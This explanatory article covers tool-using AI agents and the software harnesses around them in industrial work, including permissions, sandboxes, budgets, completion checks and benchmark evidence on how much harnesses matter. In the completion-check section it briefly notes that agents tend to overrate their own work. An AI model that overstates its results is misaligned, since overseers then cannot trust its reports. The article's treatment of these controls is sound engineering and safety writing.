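# Tool-using AI agents and their harnesses in industrial problem solving

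## What distinguishes a tool-using agent from a language model on its own?

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. A tool-using AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software that carries out the model's requests, such as a database query or a calculation, and returns the results so that the model can choose what to do next. A model on its own can explain how pumps wear out, but it needs this software to look up how a particular pump is running and arrange for someone to inspect it. Engineers have built agents to program machine controllers, diagnose failing chillers, propose operating temperatures for distillation columns and search for better chip layouts.

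### Models, tool calls and harnesses

On its own, a language model answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot run anything. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, the model can indicate that a tool should be used, but other software has to run it. The model does this by writing a tool call in a structured format, for example the name of a function that reads sensors, followed by a sensor's identifier and a time range. The receiving program runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model gets on its next turn. The harness is all the software around the model, including this loop, the tools and the permissions, and an agent is a model plus a harness.

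The vocabulary is new. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, credits the formula "agent = model + harness" to a series of articles that Trivedy wrote in early 2026 for LangChain, a maker of agent software. Some papers call the harness a "scaffold", though Hugging Face also records a narrower use in which the scaffold is only the instructions, tool descriptions and formats that the model works from.

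In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) proposes four conditions that software must meet to count as a harness. It must run a loop in which each action follows from the last observation. It must give the model tools that can change an outside environment as well as read it. It must select what enters the model's context (the text supplied at each call) according to the task, and mechanically cutting text that has grown too long does not count. It must also include at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on the number of tool calls.

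Requiring an agent to alter its environment suits coding agents, Macedo's subject, but is too strict for industry. It would exclude a diagnostic system that chooses which plant sensors to read next and then reports to an engineer. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead requires autonomous action toward specified objectives, with the model central to interpreting the situation and to choosing and executing actions. Henkel and colleagues concede that some assistants in their survey are borderline cases and might be better described as interactive tools. The workable criterion is whether the model uses the results of earlier steps to choose the next one.

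### A worked example: a pump that may be losing efficiency

The following case is invented. An operator suspects that a water pump is wasting power. A pump's efficiency is the useful power it gives the water divided by the power that the motor delivers to its shaft:

efficiency = density × gravity × flow × head / shaft power

Head is the height to which the pump could lift the water, a way of expressing the pressure it adds. A model alone can state this formula, list likely causes such as a worn impeller, and ask for the readings. It has no access to the readings, so any figure it gave for this pump's present efficiency would be a guess. An agent can go further:

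| Step | What the model decides or writes | What ordinary software does |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Chooses the three quantities and writes the request | Checks permission, queries the plant's database and returns 0.05 cubic metres a second, 40 m and 30 kW |
| Calculation | Picks the formula and fills in the values | Computes 1,000 × 9.81 × 0.05 × 40 = 19,620 W, or 19.62 kW, and divides by 30 kW to get 65.4% |
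| Comparison | Requests the data sheet and judges whether the gap matters | Finds the sheet, which lists 78% at this flow |
| Work order | Describes the problem and proposes an inspection | Saves a draft and holds it until a maintenance planner approves it |

At 78% the pump would need about 25.2 kW for the same duty, so it is drawing nearly 5 kW too much. The planner can weigh that against the cost of a repair.

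Ordinary software does the arithmetic exactly, but the result will still be wrong if the inputs are wrong. Suppose the 30 kW was the electrical power going into the motor, and the motor is 93% efficient. The shaft then receives 27.9 kW, so the pump's efficiency is 70.3%, not the 65.4% that the calculator returns when 30 kW is entered as the shaft power. The gap to the data sheet shrinks from 12.6 percentage points to 7.7.

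This is why a common account of how the model and harness divide the work needs correcting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns reasoning entirely to the model and execution, memory and logging to the harness, which does not second-guess the model's outputs. But Macedo's fourth condition requires some control that holds regardless of what the model writes. For equipment, Macedo's position is stronger, because a harness configured with the signals that measure shaft power can reject the wrong one before anybody schedules a repair.

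### Chatbots, document retrieval, workflows and agents

In *Building effective agents*, a note on an essay of the same name, Willison complains that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. The pump example helps distinguish four systems that are often called agents.

A chatbot is a model with a conversation window. Asked about the pump, it gives the formula and some general advice.

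With document retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The search might find the pump's data sheet, and the model could then report that the pump should reach 78%. In the simple form, the search runs once and the model answers once, so the answer doesn't take the pump's current state into account.

A workflow can do much more. An engineer writes a program that fetches the readings every night, computes the efficiency, compares it with the data sheet and calls a model to write a readable note on the result. This program would find the 65.4%. But the engineer fixed the order of steps in advance. If the flow meter sticks at zero, the workflow reports an efficiency of zero unless somebody foresaw that fault and wrote a branch for it.

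An agent given the same zero can request the valve position or a reading from a second meter and change its plan according to the answer, though it may not do so. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, the essay Willison praised, defines a workflow as a system in which predefined code paths direct the model and its tools, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works, because agents cost more and their errors can compound. By that advice, the nightly check of two hundred pumps should be a workflow. An agent is better suited to finding out why one of the pumps has declined, because the useful next measurement depends on the result of the last.

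The boundary between a language model and an agent is not sharp. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call with no outside action as the limiting case of an agent. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades industrial agents on five levels. At the lowest, a person sets the goal, selects the key procedures and makes the final decision, so "agent" is a very loose term for the system. The pump agent belongs on the second level because it completes a well-defined task within set bounds and needs a person when something falls outside them. The top three levels are, in order, expertise in a whole industrial scenario, autonomy across several processes, and self-improvement.

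### The layers of an industrial site

What an agent can do to a plant depends on where it connects. Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office systems. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the control loop, the basic unit of OT. A sensor measures a property and sends the value to a controller, which compares it with a setpoint, the target value, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve or motor. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs in a continuous cycle.

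The invented pump sits at the bottom of several such layers. A flow meter measures the water, and a PLC opens or closes a valve to hold the flow at 0.05 cubic metres a second. This is regulatory control, which corrects disturbances within seconds. Above it, supervisory control coordinates many loops and sends them setpoints. In this example, it sets the flow to supply a heat exchanger downstream. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a further layer in chemical plants, real-time optimisation, which recalculates the most economical setpoints every few hours or days.

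Other systems don't control equipment directly. A historian stores past readings. A manufacturing execution system tracks production on the shop floor, while maintenance and planning software keeps records of work orders, spare parts, staff and customers' orders. The pump agent reads from the historian and writes to the maintenance system, and has no connection to the PLC.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, divides a site into levels from 0 (field devices) to 5 (the business network). Predictive models trained on sensor data typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Timing is part of the reason. NIST gives cycle times for control loops from milliseconds to minutes, and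 a large model can take seconds to produce one answer, with no guarantee of producing the same answer twice. An agent therefore has enough time to propose a new setpoint every hour, but not to replace the PLC.

The safety instrumented system is separate from all these layers, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. It brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a predetermined limit. If pressure in the pump's discharge line rises too far, it stops the pump regardless of the PLC's commands. This independence lets it protect the plant from an agent's mistakes. Historically, engineers kept such systems physically and logically separate from the other controls, but NIST notes that some modern designs communicate with the control system or combine both functions in one device. Sites with these designs need to check whether an agent's commands could also reach the safety system.

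### Older industrial agents and ordinary automation

Factories had software agents long before language models. In *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control*, Bussmann and Schild of the carmaker DaimlerChrysler described a production line run by auction. Each workpiece offers its next task, the machines bid for it, and the workpiece chooses a winner based on the machine's queue and whether material can flow out of it. A machine whose output is blocked eventually stops accepting work, which signals the bottleneck up the line without a central planner. The publisher's biography credits Bussmann with bringing into operation what was probably the first full-scale industrial control system of this type.

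Such agents made real decisions, but only from a fixed set of options. According to Xia's *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), most earlier systems ran on IF-THEN rules or finite state machines (fixed sets of states with fixed transitions between them), so they adapted poorly to circumstances their rules didn't cover. The newer agents also do different work. In *Systematic Comparison of Software Agents and Digital Twins*, Reinpold and colleagues (2023) found the older kind mostly in the joint planning and execution of production. Henkel and colleagues compared 88 publications on model-based agents with that review. Planning fell from 35.6% of the stated purposes to 6.5%, while assistance to users rose from nothing to 30.9%. Negotiation between agents, which is central to the auction, appeared in only three of the 88. The two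 reviews selected their papers differently, so the exact differences deserve little weight, but the shift from bidding to assisting engineers is too large for selection to explain.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, describes older systems as having "thin" autonomy, the freedom to choose within a protocol that a designer has fixed. Model-based agents have "thick" autonomy because they can partly write the protocol as they go, for instance by improvising a way around a failed tool. Designers made the older systems safe largely by limiting the protocol, for example so that a machine could only bid or decline. Zhang argues that this approach does not carry over to model-based agents. The argument holds for an agent's reasoning, which nobody can list in advance, but less well for its actions, which the harness can limit. A harness that offers only one tool for reading sensors and another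 for saving drafts confines the agent to those two operations, whatever text the model writes. This limit weakens as the tools become more general, and a tool that runs any program the model writes removes most of it.

Ordinary automation, such as a PLC, a welding robot or a conveyor, repeats logic that engineers wrote and tested for a defined task. TechTarget says most current industrial agents coordinate the work around such machinery by deciding what needs attention, which part to order or when a person should review a recommendation.

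### What acting adds to the risk

A wrong answer from a chatbot has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent with access to equipment can affect the physical world directly. NIST attributes many of the differences between operational technology (OT) and office computing to the direct physical effect of OT logic. Ren and colleagues warn that without reliable verification before execution, a model's errors can damage equipment or stop production. CISA and its partners conclude that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

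In the pump example, the agent's mistakes become more serious as it gains more access. If it has confused motor power with shaft power and can only chat, it wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time. If it can issue work orders, it sends a crew to dismantle a pump that may not need repair. If it can change setpoints, it might lower the flow to protect the pump. The PLC would apply the new setpoint within seconds and hold it, and the heat exchanger would receive too little water. The safety instrumented system would intervene only if a measurement crossed a limit, so the plant could waste energy or spoil product for days without triggering it.

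An agent's actions also change the measurements it reads afterward. A pump that normally runs near its most efficient flow becomes less efficient when a valve throttles it. If the agent mistakenly lowered the flow this way, it would then measure a lower efficiency. Unless it compared that figure with the data sheet's value for the new flow, it would take the effect of its own mistake as proof that the pump was wearing out.

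## How does a harness turn model output into work?

The loop that connects a model to its tools is simple. Most of the engineering goes into choosing what to include in the model's input, limiting what the model can do, and testing whether the task is finished.

### The loop

In outline, the program looks like this:

```
until a budget runs out:
    context = instructions + tool descriptions + selected history
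    reply   = model(context)
    if reply contains no tool call:
        if the completion check passes: stop and return the reply
        otherwise: record the failure and start the next pass
    call = parse(reply)
    if call is malformed or forbidden: result = an error message
    otherwise: result = execute(call)
    record(call, result)
stop and report what is unfinished
```

In the pump example, fetching the readings takes one pass and doing the calculation takes another. The harness adds error messages to the history like any other result, so the model can correct a misspelt sensor name on the next pass.

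A working harness can be very small. Mini-SWE-agent, one of the eleven coding agents in *Harness Engineering*, has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, a command shell. OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines. Mini-SWE-agent and much larger systems have benchmark scores in the same range, according to their developers, though the scores come from different models and dates. Most of the extra code in the larger systems handles safety, recovery and the user interface.

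### From ReAct to the harnesses of 2026

The alternation of reasoning and action goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a few human-written examples that cycle through thought, action and observation, and let it search Wikipedia with three commands. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the context and can steer the next action. The researchers then sorted a sample of wrong answers by cause. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned and none when it could also search. But with search, 47% of the failures came from faulty reasoning, including runs that got stuck repeating the same thought and action, and 23% came from searches that found nothing useful.

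In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) designed an interface for the language model, which they treated as a new kind of user, badly served by a shell designed for people. The file viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time, a search with more than 50 hits returned a request for a narrower query, and the editor discarded any change that failed a syntax check. On a 300-task test with the same model, the agent solved 10.7 percentage points more tasks with this interface than with a plain shell, and 7 points more than with a shell whose prompt included a worked example. When the search tool showed hits one by one, as a text editor does for people, the agent paged through all of them and did worse than with no search tool.

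Harnesses in 2026 still use the ReAct loop, but the support built around it has changed. *Harness Engineering for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, separates support that makes up for a model's weaknesses from support that constrains it. Training can move planning, tool choice and error recovery into the model. Permissions, limits on side effects and audit records stay outside because they are useful only if they are independent of the model. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) gives an example of the first kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled, so developers wrote code to counteract this. The problem was largely gone in Opus 4.6, and the code became useless.

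Other parts have grown since SWE-agent, and the 2026 harnesses add memory that lasts between sessions, read-only planning modes, search over large tool catalogues and, in some cases, a second model that reviews risky commands. A plant's engineers can therefore expect to delete some of their prompts as models improve but to keep the permission list.

### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

Each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a schema that lists its arguments and their types. The pump agent's tool for reading the historian might take a sensor's identifier, a start time, an end time and a unit. The schema lets the harness reject a call that lacks an end time before the call reaches the database. If the model picks the sensor for motor input power instead of the one for shaft power, the harness can't detect the mistake because both values are numbers in kilowatts, so the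 tool's description has to explain the difference.

Tool descriptions take up context on every pass. Osmani's rule of thumb is that ten focused tools work better than fifty overlapping ones. Several 2026 harnesses load only a core set of tools and let the model search for the rest. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, does this when the descriptions of external tools would fill more than 10% of the context window.

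Without a common standard, every harness would need its own connector to every database and simulator. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a harness find and call tools offered by other software. A program called an MCP server publishes its tools and their schemas. The harness passes these to the model, sends the model's calls to the server and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers a year after the protocol's introduction and announces its transfer to a fund under the Linux Foundation. According to the Model Context Protocol project's release announcement (2026), developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month by July 2026, though downloads are weak evidence of use in factories.

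The July version dropped sessions, so every request now carries what a server needs to answer it, and any copy of the server can respond. If a job needs to keep state between calls, the server issues a handle, such as the number of a simulation run, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The project's notes on the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate describe a similar handle that lets the harness check the progress of a slow job or cancel it. A server can also pause a call to request the user's confirmation. The harness collects the answer and sends the call again.

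### Context and memory

A long task produces more text than the model can take in, and models reason less well as their context fills. Harnesses therefore move material out of the context. They can save a 2,000-line log to a file and keep only its beginning and end in the context, and the model can open the file if it needs more. Seven of the eleven systems in *Harness Engineering* also have a model summarise older history once the history passes a threshold. Google's Gemini CLI does this when the history exceeds half the model's limit, and keeps the latest 30% word for word.

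*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that summaries can lose safety constraints given at the start of a task. A compression method tuned to keep task-relevant information may drop a rule that doesn't come up until the agent breaks it. For example, an operator might say at the start that the pump's flow must stay above 0.04 cubic metres a second to protect the heat exchanger. Forty steps later, the summary may include every efficiency figure but omit that limit. Mistral Vibe, a coding agent, reinserts the user's earlier messages next to the summary, which helps preserve rules the user typed. Writing the limit into the permission check is safer still, because the check works regardless of what the model's context contains.

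A harness stores memory between sessions outside the model, in files or a database. The main design choice is who approves new entries. In Codex, a background agent extracts and merges memories without human review. Gemini CLI puts proposed entries in an inbox for the user to accept. Review seems worth the effort in a plant. If an agent concludes that a flow meter reads 5% high and stores that as a fact, it may keep correcting for the error after a technician replaces the meter.

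### Permissions, sandboxes and budgets

Harnesses differ widely in which actions they allow. Codex uses written rules that allow a command, forbid it or require approval. A separate model session can decide whether to approve the command, and the harness treats a timeout or a garbled verdict as a refusal. OpenCode, an open-source harness, allows almost anything inside the project folder by default. Hermes blocks twelve kinds of command, such as formatting a disk, even when the user has turned approvals off.

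MCP servers can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to the outside world. By default, the protocol treats an unlabeled tool as able to modify data, destructive, unsafe to repeat and connected to the outside world. These labels are only hints, because a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A read-only label on the historian can spare an engineer some confirmation prompts, but it takes a database account without write permission to protect the data.

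A sandbox is a restricted environment for running the agent's programs, usually with limited access to files and networks. Codex and Gemini CLI build theirs from operating system features. Pi, a minimalist harness, has no sandbox because its developers argued that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". In industrial use, a sandbox can contain a faulty calculation script but not the effects of an approved call that changes a setpoint, since that call is supposed to reach the plant.

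Retries need similar care. The harness can resend a request for a reading that times out, but if a request to create a work order times out, the order may already exist, and a second request could dispatch two crews. The harness can give each order a unique number so that the maintenance system ignores duplicates. Replies that hit the model's length limit are another hazard, because software that repairs incomplete text can turn an incomplete tool call into a valid one. For example, a flow setpoint of 0.05, cut off after "0.0", becomes a valid setpoint of zero. Pi runs none of the tool calls in a truncated reply.

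Budgets cap the passes, money or time that a run may use. Hermes allows 90 passes by default. Gemini CLI allows 100 turns and aborts after five identical tool calls, which would stop the kind of loop that Yao and colleagues saw. OpenCode instead lets the user decide what to do after three identical calls. Gemini CLI's rule may need changing in a plant, where an agent has good reason to repeat the same temperature request five times while a tank warms up.

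### Logs and completion checks

OpenHands, another open-source harness, appends every event to a permanent log and can replay a run from it. The July version of MCP standardises the labels that connect records from different programs, so an engineer can follow one call from the harness through the MCP server to the database behind it. For the pump, a useful log would include the readings with their times, the text the model received at each step and the name of the planner who approved the work order.

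In many harnesses a run ends when the model stops calling tools, without an independent check that the work is finished. A completion check is a test that the work must pass before the harness accepts it as done. Hermes rejects the final answer and continues the loop if the agent has changed a program without producing fresh evidence that it works. Aider, an older coding agent, checks the syntax of each edit, can run tests and by default sends errors back to the model up to three times. OpenHands can use a second model to judge the result. Osmani, drawing on Anthropic's engineering reports, prefers a separate evaluator because agents tend to overrate their own work.

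Where a real test exists, it is better evidence than another model's opinion. The pump agent's harness could reject a work order unless the three readings cover the same period and the data-sheet efficiency is for the measured flow. These conditions are easy to program, but meeting them does not establish that the impeller is worn.

### One agent, a plan or a team

The simplest arrangement is one agent in a loop. The agent can react to whatever it finds, but it works through the steps largely in sequence and its history keeps growing. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the harness resends the full history every time, 50 steps send 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 50,000 = 1,275,000 tokens. Providers can cache repeated text to lower the price, and compressing the history reduces the number of tokens but may lose information. *From Question Answering to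 Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off as adaptability against stability. A free loop handles surprises better but is more likely to drift or repeat a failure.

A plan-first agent writes out the steps before it carries them out. The coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral all have a planning mode in which the agent can read but not change the project. In Mistral Vibe's version, the agent can write only to the plan file until the user approves the plan. Planning takes some extra model calls and the reviewer's time, but it lets a person reject a bad plan before the agent carries out any of it. This matters more when the agent operates valves than when it edits text files. However, the plan relies on what the agent knew beforehand. If the pump's flow meter is stuck, a plan to compare efficiencies and order an impeller is worthless, and the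 harness must let the model write a new one. Many systems therefore make a plan and then run a free loop within it.

In a team of agents, a coordinator divides the job among sub-agents, each with its own context, and combines their reports. Hermes runs up to three sub-agents at once by default, and they can use only tools that the coordinator also has.

*RoboTeam* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control groups of robot arms, compared a single agent with three kinds of team on the same tasks. With the model gpt-6.1-sol, all four systems eventually completed 27 to 29 tasks, but within six hours per task the teams had completed 22 or 23 and the single agent 14. With the largest groups of arms, the median task took the single agent 22.0 hours and the coordinated team 5.5. The rate of failed individual actions was similar throughout, so the teams were faster but not more accurate. Their speed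 required communication. The coordinated team exchanged 471 messages in the median task, compared with 184 for an adaptive system that created sub-agents only when it could share out the work. The coordinated team was 1.3 times as fast as the adaptive system but used 1.9 times as many tokens.

A competition on industrial maintenance had seemingly opposite results, but its single-agent and multi-agent runs involved different tasks. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, and the multi-agent runs took longest. The single agents answered questions within one specialty, such as sensor data or work orders, while the teams handled problems that crossed several. The figures therefore can't show that dividing a given job saves tokens. *RoboTeam* is better evidence because it varied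 only the organisation. Its speed advantage may not carry over to maintenance, however, because robot arms can move at the same time, whereas the next step in a diagnosis often has to wait for the last result.

Teams can also add errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measures this by dividing the team's error rate by that of a single agent. If one agent fails on 20 tasks in 100 and a team fails on 30, the factor is 1.5. Summaries are an obvious source of such errors. A sub-agent might report an efficiency of 65.4% without saying that it used the motor's input power, leaving the coordinator no way to notice the mistake. One agent is enough for a single pump, but a team makes more sense for a dozen suspect pumps that can be diagnosed in any order.

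### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps, every step must succeed, and each does so with probability *p*. If errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For 50 steps at 99% each, that is

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605

or 60.5%. At 100 steps it falls to 36.6%.

Now add checks that catch and repair a share *c* of the errors. A step then fails for good with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). With 90% of errors repaired, this is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the task succeeds with probability

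0.999⁵⁰ = 0.951

or 95.1%. To get the same result without checks, the model would need to be right on 99.9% of steps, a tenfold cut in its error rate. This is the best simple argument for putting effort into checks. It does assume that a check never rejects good work and that a repair never causes new damage.

The assumption of independence is more doubtful. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. The researchers read through failed runs and estimated that something like this occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). They caution that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective on such tasks. *The Horizon Gap* treats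 independent errors as a useful starting model rather than an established law. Its survey of the evidence suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, for reasons that nobody can yet predict reliably.

Dependence between errors can raise the overall success rate. Suppose that in a 50-step task, 90% of runs start with the right sensor and then succeed on 99.9% of steps, while 10% start with the wrong one and succeed on only 90.9%. The average across all steps is still 99%. But the good runs finish correctly 95.1% of the time and the bad runs less than 1%, which gives 85.7% overall, compared with 60.5% if errors were independent. The average success rate per step is therefore of rather little use for predicting success on long tasks. In this example, the best place for a check is right after the choice of sensor, because the wrong choice makes later steps more likely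 to fail.

If the agent and its completion check both use the same outdated data sheet, the check will approve the wrong conclusion every time, and the 90% repair rate won't apply to that error. A check based on a different source, such as a second meter or a technician's measurement, is more likely to catch it.

### What industrial work demands beyond coding

A unit error can pass ordinary checks. The pump's flow of 0.05 cubic metres a second is 792.5 US gallons a minute. If the historian returns 792.5 "gallons a minute" and the agent reads these as imperial gallons, which are about 20% larger, the calculated efficiency rises from 65.4% to 78.5%. The data sheet gives 78%, so the failing pump looks healthy and no range check will catch the error. The tool should return the exact unit with each value, and ordinary software should do the conversion.

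Mismatched time stamps cause similar trouble. An efficiency figure is valid only if flow, head and power come from the same period. One system may record universal time and another local time, or one value may be an hourly average and another a momentary reading. If an operator moved a valve between the measurements, the agent will combine data from two operating states. The harness can prevent this by requiring a time zone and an averaging period in every request and blocking calculations that combine readings that don't match.

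Mistakes are also easier to undo in software than in a plant. OpenCode takes a snapshot of the project at each step and can restore the files after a bad edit, but nobody can restore a spoiled batch or a cracked vessel. Irreversible steps therefore need a check before they run, because a check on completion comes too late. Physical processes are also slow. A large tank may take hours to settle after a change, and an agent that looks again after five minutes may conclude that the change did nothing and repeat it. MCP's handles for slow jobs let a harness wait without keeping the model running, but an engineer still has to specify how long to wait.

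Coding agents also benefit from familiar tools. They work mainly with text files and shell commands, and Osmani notes that developers train models inside harnesses built around these operations. Engineering software for PLCs or process simulation, however, often stores projects in a vendor's own format and is designed for a person at a screen. Someone has to write a wrapper, perhaps an MCP server, that offers the useful functions as tools. The agent can't use functions the wrapper leaves out. This limits the agent, but it is also a convenient way to withhold the function that downloads a program to a live controller.

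A company that wants its data to stay on site has to check the whole harness as well as the model. Each pass sends the context to wherever the model runs, and that context may contain recipes, drawings or production figures. Memory files and logs keep further copies, and Codex can use a remote service to summarise its history.

Running the model on site keeps the context within the company's network, but the company must then supply the computing hardware and choose among models whose weights it can obtain. The harness may also need to change. Hermes, for example, converts the text "42" into the number 42 because its developers had seen openly available models send numbers as text in tool calls. This conversion is harmless for a count of spare parts, but for a pressure it could hide a missing unit, so the harness should send the call back to the model instead.

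## How much of an agent's performance comes from the harness?

Researchers disagree about how much the harness contributes. In some comparisons, the same model solves twice as many tasks in one harness as in another, while in others, changing the harness makes no more difference than rerunning the same agent. Most of the evidence comes from software repair and office work, so it applies only indirectly to industrial agents.

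### Evidence for large effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among models of similar ability. The largest differences they cite come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that runs the same models in several harnesses. On a set of 50 software-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in the SWE-agent harness and 34% in HAL's generalist harness. GPT-5 at medium effort solved 46% and 12% respectively. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 7 points, but chance can't plausibly explain 34-point gaps.

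Harnesses on public leaderboards differ in many ways at once, so the researchers also ran a factorial experiment, in which every model runs in every harness. They chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because the three had nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard. Then they set up three harnesses:

- The minimal harness kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool.
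- The improved harness summarised old steps, offered fewer tools and retried failures.
- The full harness also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could go back to an earlier state.

Each combination of model and harness attempted the same 100 tasks twice, with at most 50 steps per task. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5% and each of the other models' scores by 8.5 points. With the same harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. On average, the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models.

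Problems recorded in the logs may explain the difference in performance. In the minimal harness, agents often reached a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full harness caught failed edits and test commands that had tested nothing.

However, the ratio of 7.8 depends a lot on the study's design. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose similar models and dissimilar harnesses. Testing a strong model and a weak one with two similar harnesses would probably have given the opposite result. They limit their thesis to comparable models and don't present the ratio as universal.

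### Evidence for small effects

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models on 642 longer software tasks. Each model ran in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command shell, and in Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Most of the rest was unexplained. The harness had a larger effect on token use for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses.

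Most comparisons don't show how much scores vary between identical runs. To measure this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, repeated many of their runs unchanged. They tested seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an unchanged rerun typically changed the result, from pass to fail or the reverse, on 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, even though Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call and mini-SWE-agent sends 800.

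Some of these agents score above 90%, which leaves little room for a harness to help. But harnesses also made little difference to scores in *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a test built from the work of junior investment bankers, where scores were much lower. With Claude Opus 4.6, three harnesses scored between 52.9% and 53.2% on the grading criteria. With GPT-5.2, they scored between 54.5% and 56.7%, although the slowest took 1.8 times as long as the fastest. Each figure is an average of three runs.

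### Why 34 points and 0.3% are not comparable

A share of variance is a much harder test than a gap in points, because it measures how well the harness predicts the result of a single attempt, while a gap in points only compares two averages.

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If a fraction *p* of all attempts succeed, the variance of the outcomes is *p*(1 − *p*). Now suppose that half the attempts use one harness, half use another, and the success rates differ by *d*. Each rate is *d*/2 away from the average, so the variance between harnesses is (*d*/2)². The harness therefore explains this share of the total:

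(*d*/2)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

For harnesses that score 60% and 64%, the average is 62% and the share is

0.02² / (0.62 × 0.38) = 0.0004 / 0.2356 = 0.0017, or about 0.17%

For 34% and 68%, the average is 51% and the share is

0.17² / (0.51 × 0.49) = 0.0289 / 0.2499 = 0.116, or about 11.6%

Because the formula squares the gap, a gap 8.5 times as wide explains about 68 times as much variance. Even a doubled success rate leaves 88% of the variance unexplained. A harness that explains only 0.17% of the variance can still be worth having, since raising the success rate by 4 percentage points over 10,000 jobs means 400 more jobs completed.

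The same method works for three harnesses, so it can put the two software experiments on one scale. The gaps below, and the variance shares for the factorial experiment, follow from the published scores:

| | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst harness, averaged over models | 10.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Best minus worst model, averaged over harnesses | 1.8 points | 8.5 points |
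| Outcome variance explained by harness | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Outcome variance explained by model | 0.02% | 2.7% |

On this scale, harnesses account for 0.7% of the variance in the experiment behind the claim that they dominate, and 0.3% in the experiment behind the claim that they hardly matter. The share due to models differs far more between the two experiments, because one used three models of nearly equal ability and the other included a clearly weaker one. Neither result shows how much models or harnesses matter in general.

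The 3-point gap in the second experiment also explains more variance than it would if success rates were near 50%, because outcomes vary less when most attempts succeed. Failure rates may be more useful to an operator. Inkling failed on 15.9% of tasks in Pi and 8.4% in OpenCode, so using Pi would nearly double the number of jobs someone had to redo.

### Competent harnesses, missing tools and poor fits

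The arithmetic does not explain why some gaps are 2 points and others 34. One explanation is that well-built general harnesses give a model similar abilities, while a missing tool or a faulty connection can stop the model from working at all.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. These gaps are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers ran each combination once, and the highest and lowest of seven noisy scores tend to be further apart than the true values. The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. The researchers traced breakdowns in its runs to the choice of tools and to a failure to resume work after correcting a tool call.

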